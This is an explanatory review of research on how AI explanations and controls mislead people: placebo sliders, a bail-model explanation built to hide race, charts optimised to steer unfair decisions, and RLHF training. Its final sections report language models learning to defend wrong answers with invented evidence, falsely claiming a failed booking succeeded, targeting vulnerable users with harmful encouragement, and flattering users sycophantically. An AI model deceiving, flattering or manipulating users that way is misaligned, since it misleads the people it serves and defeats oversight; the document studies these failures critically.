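Both groups with explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave them, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which explanations were any good. Shymanski and colleagues had also expected empty explanations to please people more than none, but found no such difference. That second comparison is weaker than it looks because the agent did not appear in the group without explanations, so the researchers could only compare satisfaction with the practice session. The statements they used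 were about how well the practice had prepared people for the test, and participants had just seen their results.

The same researchers had earlier taught people two chess tactics, the fork and the pin, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Participants practised on simple puzzles with no explanations, empty ones or useful ones, and then took a test without help. Again, people did significantly better after useful explanations than after empty ones. Both studies show that people can be content with an explanation that has taught them nothing, but neither measured whether people trusted the agent more than they should have.

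Language models may respond similarly to empty text. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations of the forecasts did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' reported confidence. A test with placebic explanations showed that this increase came from the presence of text, not its content. When the forecasting program received data unlike its training data, the explanations made the models less likely to flag its forecasts as unreliable. Lukassen and colleagues used the models as stand-ins for non-expert readers, but a language model's confidence score is poor evidence about human trust. The finding is more relevant to companies that use one model to check another.

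### Sliders that only shuffle

A control setting can also do nothing, like some buttons at pedestrian crossings and in lifts. It is hard to tell whether a social media setting works, because platforms seldom document exactly what their settings do and users rarely see what their feed would have looked like without the setting.

*The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied this with interviews and an online experiment. In the experiment, some people had a feed with a working slider for the popularity of posts, some had a slider that only randomised what appeared, and some had no slider. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a slider, whether or not the slider worked. The fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider.

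People often blamed themselves when the feed did not match what they expected from their settings, as many of the Facebook users in Eslami's study did when they missed a friend's post. They also found reasons why posts that seemed wrong for the setting actually fit it. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found that using the real controls people already had on social media made little difference to satisfaction. Users more often relied on their own tricks, like scrolling quickly.

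Vaccaro later joined a team that ran a larger version of the experiment, which Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) report in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They wanted to know why a fake slider would please people, and considered four possible reasons:

- Expectation: people think the slider will improve the feed, so they see an improvement.
- Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking on things with getting results, and find it satisfying in itself.
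- Availability: people like having a control even if they never touch it.
- Shuffling: a random order brings up more varied posts, so the feed really does get better.

The last of these would not be a placebo effect. To distinguish between the four, the researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of a Twitter feed. The working slider had seven positions, each showing posts in a different range of popularity. The fake slider also had seven positions, but each showed a random seventh of the feed. Both sliders were off until the user switched them on. A separate button only swapped the first two threads, to test whether clicking was enough.

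| Version of the feed | People | Used the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first, no setting | 66 | n/a |
| Random order, no setting | 66 | n/a |
| Working slider | 254 | 32% |
| Fake slider | 226 | 28% |
| Button that swaps two threads | 150 | 29% |

The 762 participants came from a random sample of US households, a much better source than the usual students or online volunteers, but the researchers had excluded 459 others for careless or incomplete answers. Participants chose some topics, browsed the resulting feed for 60 seconds, and rated how satisfied and in control they felt.

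The large effect did not reappear. Satisfaction was about the same in all five versions. The biggest gap, between the working slider and the random feed with no setting, was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. Under the researchers' model, there was a 96% chance that the true gap was below 0.45 points.

One explanation might be that fewer than a third of people touched the slider, so Hsu and colleagues looked at users and non-users separately. Those who used a slider, working or fake, were probably slightly more satisfied. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose by a similar amount. The swap button and the random order had no such effect, nor did a slider that people left alone, so the researchers favour expectation as the explanation. This evidence is weaker than the overall comparison because people chose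 whether to use the slider, and those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. The researchers also chose not to ask people what they expected, since asking can change expectations.

Hsu and colleagues tested whether the original effect depended on people caring about the feed. They had 123 people browse their own Twitter feeds, and some tried several versions in turn. Some got a slider closer to the 2018 design, which was always on and labelled only "Popularity". More than 60% of people with a slider used it this time, but average satisfaction with the working slider was still the same as with no setting. Low use therefore can't fully explain the small effect in the main experiment.

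The best remaining explanation is a difference in how the feeds worked. In the 2018 study, people saw ten posts at a time and had to move the slider to see any others. Even a fake slider was useful, because it brought up new posts. In the later study, people could keep scrolling. If this explanation is right, part of what looked like a placebo effect in 2018 was a real benefit. Hsu and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

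Research on choice in general suggests the same thing. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested in 17 experiments with 10,825 people whether choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, makes people feel more likely to get what they want. It rarely did. These results make a large effect from a fake slider less plausible, although choosing a lottery ticket differs from adjusting a feed.

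Satisfaction also differs from trust, and a minute of browsing is weak evidence about a setting that someone relies on for months. Even settings that work can influence more consequential behaviour. Hsu and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandimarte and others in which people with finer control over what they shared chose to share more.

### Low stakes and results that are hard to check

Empty explanations and settings seem most likely to work when little is at stake and people can't easily check the result. The evidence about stakes comes mainly from the photocopier experiment, where the difference between small and large favours was too uncertain to show whether stakes matter. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app, in which participants picked lunch for a fictional mother and had nothing to lose by choosing badly. They suggested testing high-risk decisions, such as medical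 ones, later.

There is somewhat better evidence that being able to check the results matters. Students could see at once when the program mistook a cat for a dog, and sensible boxes did not lead them to overrate it. People choosing pension ages saw the right answer after every practice case, and the empty explanations did not raise their scores. Users of the nutrition app could not find out whether the salad would have helped. But these experiments differed in many other ways, and none of them varied how easy the results were to check. If ease of checking does matter, it would matter even more for the long, fluent answers of language models.

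People who can't check a result may accept it without being given a reason. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), 300 Americans rated how likely ten health claims were to be true, then saw verdicts from a simulated AI fact-checker and could change their ratings. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Some came with a plausible explanation, some with an obviously poor one, and some with none. More than half of participants moved towards the AI's verdict even when it gave no explanation. Getting a verdict often had a bigger effect than the kind of explanation that came with it. An explanation with no content can't add much if the verdict alone already persuades most people.

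Who seems to be giving the reason may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another study they cite, by Lee, Kim and others, empty explanations made human comment moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. This would fit the idea that the photocopier result was partly due to manners. But the question is open, because a third study they cite, by Pias and colleagues, found that empty explanations made people considerably more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did.

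A false claim may be more effective than an empty one. Hsu and colleagues recount that around 2014 the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of how well they matched. Users who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start a conversation and keep it going as those who saw a low one. Unlike an empty reason, the score was a definite claim about the other person, and users had little way to check it except by getting in touch.

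## The bail study: an explanation that leaves out race and gender

An explanation can be detailed, match almost everything a model does, and still mislead people because of what its author left out. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested this in *How do I fool you?* with a model for bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail for a trial that may be months away. By law, the judge should release only people they believe won't flee or commit another crime, so a model that predicts these outcomes could help. But a judge who can't see how the model works may have only an explanation to help them decide whether to trust it.

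### Building a model that people would reject

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, all of whom had at least some familiarity with the bail process and 16 of whom said they knew it in depth. The researchers had court records on about 32,000 defendants from 1990 to 2009, with 37 facts about each. They asked the students which of these facts a model should use or leave out. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to use whether the defendant had been in jail before and had ever failed to appear in court.

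The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students most wanted. The model was a short set of if-then rules, and its predictions were right for about 83% of the defendants in a test set. It had different rules for Black defendants than for everyone else. For example, when a 30-year-old man has no convictions, earns $30,000 a year and doesn't pay rent, the model rates him as risky if he is Black and as not risky if he is white.

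The researchers treated this model as a black box and had a program search for other short sets of rules that gave the same answers as often as possible. By controlling which facts the program could use, they obtained three explanations of the same model. One included race, gender, jail record and missed court dates, and another included none of these. The third included jail record and missed court dates but not race or gender. Under its rules, someone facing a felony charge was risky if they had been arrested before and had ever missed a court date. The model itself did not use missed court dates, although a judge might well reason this way.

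### Why a perfect match can still mislead

Developers usually judge this kind of explanation by its fidelity. If *B* is the model, *E* is the explanation and *x* is the facts about one defendant, then the error *L*(*E*, *B*) is the probability that *E*(*x*) differs from *B*(*x*) for a random defendant, and fidelity is 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*). People usually assume that an explanation with high fidelity will reveal any bias in the model.

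Lakkaraju and Bastani disprove this with an example that has only two features, a permitted *x*₁ and a forbidden *x*₂, which are equal for every person.

- The model answers "risky" when *x*₂ is zero or more, so it uses only the forbidden feature.
- The explanation answers "risky" when *x*₁ is zero or more, so it uses only the permitted feature.
- Since *x*₁ = *x*₂ for everyone, the two conditions hold for exactly the same people. The explanation and the model never disagree, so *L*(*E*, *B*) = 0 and fidelity is 100%.

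People who judge the model by the features in its explanation will accept it, although they would have rejected it if they had seen the real rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading when it leads people to wrongly trust or distrust a model.

The deception in this example can do harm even though a model that used the permitted feature would have treated everyone the same way. The treatment is the same only while the two features stay equal. If they differ, the explanation gives wrong predictions, as Daniel found when he paid off his debts and the bank turned him down again. Even if they always stay equal, using the permitted feature discriminates just as much as using the forbidden one, so people should have objected to it too.

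Real features rarely match perfectly, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. It shows that a misleading explanation with high fidelity exists if two conditions hold. First, the forbidden features can be inferred from the others, so a substitute model that doesn't use them directly can make nearly the same decisions as the original. Second, a simple set of rules that uses only features people find acceptable can describe the substitute well.

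Suppose that a bail model uses race, in a city where Black and white residents mostly live in different zip codes. A substitute model that uses zip code instead of race disagrees with the original about 2% of defendants. The best simple explanation of the original, which mentions race, disagrees with it about 1%. Explaining the substitute with only acceptable facts adds another 1% to the error. The theorem then adds up the possible disagreements:

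1% + 2% + 2% + 1% = 6%

The 2% appears twice because the argument goes from the original model to the substitute and back again. The zip code explanation therefore has a fidelity of at least 94%, and anyone who would accept 90% has no reason to reject it. (The published definition of the last 1% has its sign reversed, but the result holds once this is corrected.)

Fidelity is also an average over all defendants, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. The explanation that left out race and gender but included the wanted facts had a fidelity of 98.2% on a test set of about 8,000 people, so it disagreed with the model about roughly 140 of them. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't report who these people were, and the average would be the same if most of them were Black men.

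### What the students trusted

Forty-one of the students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the three explanations, chosen at random. The researchers warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, then asked: "Based on this explanation, would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?"

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
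|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender raised trust much more than adding the wanted facts did. Leaving them out raised trust by 61 percentage points when the wanted facts were also missing, and by 78 points when those facts were included. Adding the wanted facts raised trust by only 1 point when race and gender were visible, and by 18 points when they weren't. The students' written reasons fit this pattern, since most were about whether race and gender appeared. Fidelity was nearly the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences.

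The groups were small. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give their sizes, but the percentages fit 1 student out of 11, 1 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 8 out of 9. If those counts are right, 15 of the 19 students who saw no mention of race and gender trusted the model, compared with 2 of the 21 who saw them mentioned. A gap that large would occur by chance far less than once in 10,000 experiments. The 18-point gain from adding the wanted facts is much less certain, because one or two students could account for it.

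The paper's headline figure, that the misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model, also depends heavily on one student, the only one who trusted the model after seeing its actual rules. If a second student in that group had trusted it, the figure would have been about 4.9.

### What the result depends on

The study measured trust with one yes-or-no question, and nobody used the model to make a decision. The students knew something about bail, but they were not judges and had no responsibility for the outcome. The question also described the explanation as the work of "state-of-the-art ML", which may have made it more persuasive. Everyone received the warning about correlations, so the study can't show whether the warning helped, though it clearly didn't help enough.

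More fundamentally, the study has no independent measure of whether the model deserved trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani counted it as untrustworthy because students who saw its rules said they wouldn't trust it. The paper does not report whether the model made more mistakes about Black defendants than about white ones. Using race to decide who goes to jail is objectionable whatever the error rates, so the paper's verdict on this model is easy to accept. But the same method would count a good model as untrustworthy if people disliked it for a bad reason.

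The study's design also makes the result less surprising. The researchers asked students which facts a model should leave out, then found that the students rejected explanations containing those facts. Asking first may have made them look for race and gender in particular. The study's contribution is to show that when an explanation left out race and gender, most students took this as good evidence that the model didn't use them. This resembles confirmation bias, which Lakkaraju and Bastani say they were the first to explore in explanations of black boxes. The students saw a reasonable set of rules that matched their own views, and had no obvious reason to look further.

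Someone who wanted to repeat this outside a laboratory would need to learn what the audience objects to, but a short survey was enough for that. They would not need to make up results, because the fidelity figures were real.

### Letting users ask questions

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people query the model instead of giving them a single fixed explanation. A judge could ask how the model treats defendants of different races and get back a set of rules organised by race. They tried this with the six students who had not taken part in the main test, and only one trusted the model. This is close to the result for students who saw the actual rules, but with only six people, the true rate could be anything from almost zero to over 60%.

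The remedy also depends on the user asking the right question. These students had already said the model should not use race, so they knew to ask about it. Someone who didn't suspect a problem might never ask. The model's owner would also have to provide a tool that gives accurate answers, and an owner who wants to hide something could leave out the option to ask about race.

### Accurate explanations of biased models

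Later experiments used different tasks instead of repeating the bail study. The closest is in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). It used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer in the United States, and that everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate.

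Eighty-three people looked at eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions and judged whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little else. A second group also saw the model's accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics, profiles of similar candidates, and charts of each candidate's scores. This information was accurate, but none of it showed which facts the model used. People who saw all of it agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. They reported more trust than the group that saw the least.

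Every profile in this experiment listed race and other facts that the model ignored, and the extra detail encouraged people to think that the model considered everything. Only three of the 83 people showed even a partial understanding of what the model used. Unlike the bail study, this one measured what people did with the predictions as well as what they said. But none of the groups saw the model's actual rule, so the experiment tests the effect of adding irrelevant detail and can't confirm the effect of leaving out race and gender.

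The design of a chart can have a similar effect. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) ran surveys with 818 people, using a loan model that favoured men. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to notice the bias. The researchers compared six kinds of chart, and people trusted the model most with one that they understood poorly. In a follow-up experiment, changing the design so that people noticed less bias raised trust slightly, even though the model was just as biased and people understood it about as well. The owner of a biased model could therefore gain trust without falsifying anything, by choosing a standard chart that is hard to understand.

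### When the explanation is honest but names a stand-in

The theorem about zip codes concerns a model that uses race and an explanation that hides it. A model can also use zip code itself, and then an accurate explanation will mention zip code and not race. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people notice the bias in such cases. Their 350 participants judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that was biased against women. The model used the applicant's gender directly for some participants, and for others it used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some people in each condition also saw an accurate chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction.

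Showing gender in the chart helped people recognise that the model was unfair. People whose chart showed the university were no more likely to notice than people who had no chart. So a faithful explanation is not enough for people to notice unfairness if they don't connect the information it gives with the group that is harmed.

Noticing the bias did not lead to fairer decisions either. In both conditions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who didn't. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions instead of challenging them. This is a problem for the bail study, which relies on a trust question, because someone can say that a model is unfair and still follow it.

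When the researchers disclosed that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women, people without a chart recognised the unfairness, but their decisions were just as unequal. People who also had a chart approved more women and made fairer decisions. To decide more fairly, people seemed to need to know that the model was biased, which fact the bias was linked to, and how that fact affected the case in front of them.

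Another experiment gives a more optimistic result, but its evidence is weak. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias, in an order that varied between people. The researchers simulated the advice and the bias figures. The gap between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when people worked alone, 17 with advice, and 11 with both advice and the chart.

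However, each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Someone who is right 60% of the time, whatever the candidate's race, will show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Most of the reported improvement would therefore appear even if the chart had no effect. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but this calculation suggests that they did.

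### Checking whether an explanation is honest

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that model owners can also make standard explanation methods hide a model's bias. Its example is a bank that rejects a loan application. The applicant could use a truthful explanation to prove discrimination in court, so the bank has a reason to give one that is hard to contest. The bank could use one model to make decisions and another to produce explanations, and the applicant would not know because banks keep their models confidential.

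ExpProof uses cryptography to prevent this switch. The bank first publishes a commitment, which fixes its model without revealing it. With each decision, it sends the applicant a mathematical proof that it computed the explanation from that model, using an agreed method. In tests on small neural networks with the standard version of the method, producing a proof took up to a minute and a half and checking it took about a tenth of a second.

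Such a proof would not have exposed the bail explanations. The researchers computed all three from the real model, but chose a method that left out certain facts. If a court had accepted that method in advance, the proof would have confirmed that the researchers had followed it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: an owner could train the model to produce innocent-looking explanations while making biased decisions.

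It is also hard to catch an owner who produces many honest explanations and shows only the most flattering. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines this problem in explanations of what would have changed a decision, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income". There are usually several true answers, and methods for finding them vary in which ones they return. The paper concludes that cherry-picking can look exactly like this ordinary variation, even to a checker with a lot of access. Because checks afterwards offer only limited protection, it recommends setting rules in advance for how owners generate and report explanations.

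An auditor can change one fact about a person and see whether the decision changes, instead of relying on the algorithm's explanation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates this test for language models that write out their reasoning before deciding. A program suggests facts that might affect a decision, then creates pairs of applications that differ only in one of these facts. If the decisions shift in one direction and the model's reasoning rarely cites the fact, the program reports a hidden bias.

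Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12% of the responses where its decision had flipped. The gender and race biases their method found favoured women and minority applicants, mostly by 2 to 6 points. When they deliberately gave a model secret biases, the method detected 85% of them.

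The same check would have exposed the bail model quickly, because changing the 30-year-old man's race from white to Black changes his rating. But the check only covers the facts that a person or program chooses to test. If the model had used zip code in place of race, changing his race alone would have made no difference, and the checker would have had to change his zip code.

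## Optimising explanations and answers against users' responses

In the bail study, law students told the researchers which facts they objected to, and the researchers then chose by hand what to hide. Someone with records of how people react to explanations could skip both steps. A program could learn from the records which explanations lead to which decisions, then search for one that produces the decision its operator wants, even if the operator doesn't know why it works.

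*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) showed that optimising explanations against users' responses can work with a small amount of data. Companies do something similar with chatbots' answers when they train the chatbots on people's ratings.

### Learning how people react

Li and Yin recruited Americans online for four tasks. In two, people read a short profile and judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other two, they judged whether a snippet of text was biased or toxic. Each time, they saw an AI's recommendation and a chart that scored how much each fact or word had contributed to the recommendation. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate such scores. The researchers also randomly hid or exaggerated some scores to record how people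 reacted to a wider range of charts.

Between 42 and 80 people did each task, making 15 decisions each. The researchers trained a small neural network, *H*(*x*, *m*, *e*), on these decisions to predict a person's decision from the case *x*, the AI's recommendation *m* and the explanation *e*. A program can then use the network to search for a different explanation that makes a chosen decision more likely, while keeping the case and recommendation fixed. Li and Yin required the scores in the new chart to still add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the chart would not contradict it.

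The search does not use the AI model. The bail explanations left out important facts, but the researchers had fitted them to the real model, and they predicted its answers well. Here the program made up the scores, and any resemblance to the AI's actual reasons was a coincidence. An outsider who could change the chart before it reached the user would therefore not need access to the AI.

The network predicted 65% to 79% of people's choices correctly, depending on the task. That accuracy is modest, because each choice had only two options and people often follow an AI's advice. Li and Yin don't report how well a simple rule like "people do what the AI recommends" would have done. But a manipulator only needs to shift decisions on average, and the data cost only about $330 in base payments ($1.20 to each of 272 people), plus bonuses of up to $1 each.

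### Steering people towards unfair decisions

Li and Yin then simulated an attacker who wants people to discriminate. Their program searched for charts that would lead people to judge men as high earners and women as low earners, and to expect Black defendants to reoffend and white defendants not to. In the text tasks, it tried to get people to call Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and to call texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted Black people. New participants, in groups of 59 to 92, saw either these charts or ordinary LIME or SHAP charts. The AI's recommendations were the same whichever chart people saw.

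The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in two error rates. The first was the false positive rate, such as how often participants predicted that defendants who did not reoffend would do so. If participants made this mistake for 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 25% of the white ones, the gap would be 15 percentage points. The second was the false negative rate, such as how often participants predicted that defendants who did reoffend would not.

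| Task | Accuracy of the AI | People who supplied training data | Choices predicted correctly | Effect of hostile charts on unfairness | Effect of helpful charts on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 76% | 78 | 74% | Wider gap in false positives | Rose |
| Reoffending | 62% | 80 | 79% | Wider gap in false positives | Rose |
| Media bias | 79% | 72 | 65% | Wider gap in false negatives | Rose |
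| Toxicity | 86% | 42 | 76% | Marginal evidence of a wider gap in false positives | No clear change |

The manipulated charts significantly increased unfairness on one of the two measures in three of the four tasks, and marginally in the fourth. Testing two measures in each task meant eight chances of a significant result. If the charts had no effect and the eight tests were independent, three or more significant results would occur less than 1% of the time. The tests are not fully independent, because both measures come from the same people, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

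The conditions favoured the attacker. People spent six or seven minutes on the whole study, had only a small bonus at stake, and, after the five practice questions, did not learn whether their decisions were right. A judge who has handled such cases for years might be harder to manipulate.

### Whether people failed to notice

Li and Yin conclude that people generally don't notice anything abnormal in the manipulated charts. They base this on a questionnaire at the end of the study, in which participants rated the explanations for usefulness, transparency and other qualities, and said whether they would trust the AI's decisions based on them. In most tasks, participants rated the manipulated charts about the same as the ordinary ones.

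But the researchers didn't ask participants to look for tampering, or ask them afterwards whether a chart had seemed wrong. Each person saw only one kind of chart, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who found a chart odd might have assumed that the AI was odd, or that they had misunderstood the chart. The researchers also adjusted the ratings of usefulness and transparency for how much each person trusted AI. If a bad chart lowers trust as well as those ratings, the adjustment could hide part of the difference. The results support a weaker claim, that people who weren't looking for manipulation did not rate the manipulated charts noticeably lower.

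In the toxicity task, people trusted the AI less with manipulated charts than with LIME charts (p < 0.01), and there was marginal evidence that they found the manipulated charts a poorer match for their own reasoning. This was also the task people were best at. The researchers estimated that people working alone would get 76% of the toxicity questions right, compared with 54% to 61% in the other tasks. Most people know which words make a sentence offensive, so a chart that highlights the wrong ones probably looks strange to them, just as boxes over a patch of background looked strange to students judging photos of cats and dogs. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only one of the four tasks.

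In the other three tasks, people's decisions changed while their reported trust did not. This makes sense because the program could not change the AI's recommendations and had to influence decisions by making some recommendations more convincing and others less. If the AI predicts that a Black defendant will not reoffend, the attacker wants the participant to overrule it, so a chart that supports the prediction weakly is best. If the AI predicts that another Black defendant will reoffend, the attacker wants a chart that supports the prediction strongly. The participant trusts the AI too little in the first case and too much in the second, so their overall trust may not change.

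### The same method with a better aim

Li and Yin also used the method to help people make more accurate decisions. They kept the network but changed the target to a best guess at the correct answer, which combined the AI's recommendation with a prediction of what people would decide on their own. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the toxicity task, people already got more than 80% right with ordinary charts, so there was less room for improvement. Again, people rated the explanations no differently from ordinary charts.

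This doesn't show that people got better at telling good advice from bad. The best guess was at most three percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so the program was probably encouraging people to follow the AI most of the time. In the media bias task, the AI was right about 80% of the time and people working alone an estimated 55%, so anyone who followed the AI more often would have scored higher. Li and Yin also measured over-reliance and under-reliance, but they stress accuracy.

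Even people who made better decisions had a false picture of why the AI had recommended those decisions. The program produced its charts without using the AI model, so they would be just as convincing if the model started making recommendations for bad reasons. The trust they produce is therefore unwarranted under the causal condition, however good the results are.

Li and Yin cite two earlier studies that used models of human behaviour. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou adjusted the confidence level that an AI displayed so that people would rely on it more appropriately. Lu and others planned attacks to reduce people's trust in an AI.

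### Protecting records of users' behaviour

Because the helpful and harmful versions need the same data, Li and Yin call for better protection of records of how people interact with AI. They give access to their own data and code only to people who apply and meet their criteria. Afterwards, they also told each participant who had seen manipulated charts that the charts did not show the AI's real reasons. They suggest teaching people about AI explanations in advance, but did not test whether this would help.

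Protecting existing records of users' responses would not stop the system's owner, who already has them, or an attacker with a few hundred dollars, who could pay people to produce new ones as Li and Yin did. Protection matters more for large, detailed records of how particular people respond. Li and Yin's network predicted how participants in general would react, without accounting for who was deciding, but a program with a long history of someone's choices might learn what works on that person.

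### Training on people's approval

Many developers of language models build a model of people's reactions. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model corresponds to Li and Yin's network, and the answer corresponds to the chart. This training rewards predicted approval, even though the developers may want only good answers.

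Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the consequences on two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge whether the models' work was correct. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more when they judged correctly.

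| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, trained to pass two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After the first kind of training, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the reading answers, which is worse than guessing. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading answers and spent slightly longer on the programs than before training.

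The reading model had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and to keep its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the version from before training.

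When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The training signal was therefore the main problem. The same remedy can be used for any task whose answers a computer can check, but not for tasks like giving advice on a family argument.

The programming result is less direct than the others. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators used similar ones. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes.

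### How a small preference grows

Optimising for approval can also favour answers that agree with the user. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees with it in 40% of its answers and corrects it in the other 60%. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and *β* is 1, the share of answers that agree becomes:

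0.4*e* / (0.4*e* + 0.6) ≈ 64%

If *β* is 2, the share rises to 83%. For the same two values of *β*, a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 3% and 7%. The same bias in the reward therefore adds many more percentage points of agreement when the model starts out about as likely to agree as not.

In practice, rewards vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues show that light training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough. They trace the gap in rewards to bias in people's ratings. In their experiments, such gaps are common and predict which way a model's behaviour will shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

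A model may also learn to treat some users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried and failed to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see what had happened, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another task, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

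Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were often no worse than before training. However, all the users were simulated, and the descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Vulnerable people would be harder to identify among real users.

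### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

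The update introduced several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

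Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update on the basis of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had thus used users' ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a bias towards flattery in the training signal would also have made the result look good. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when users' ratings are good.

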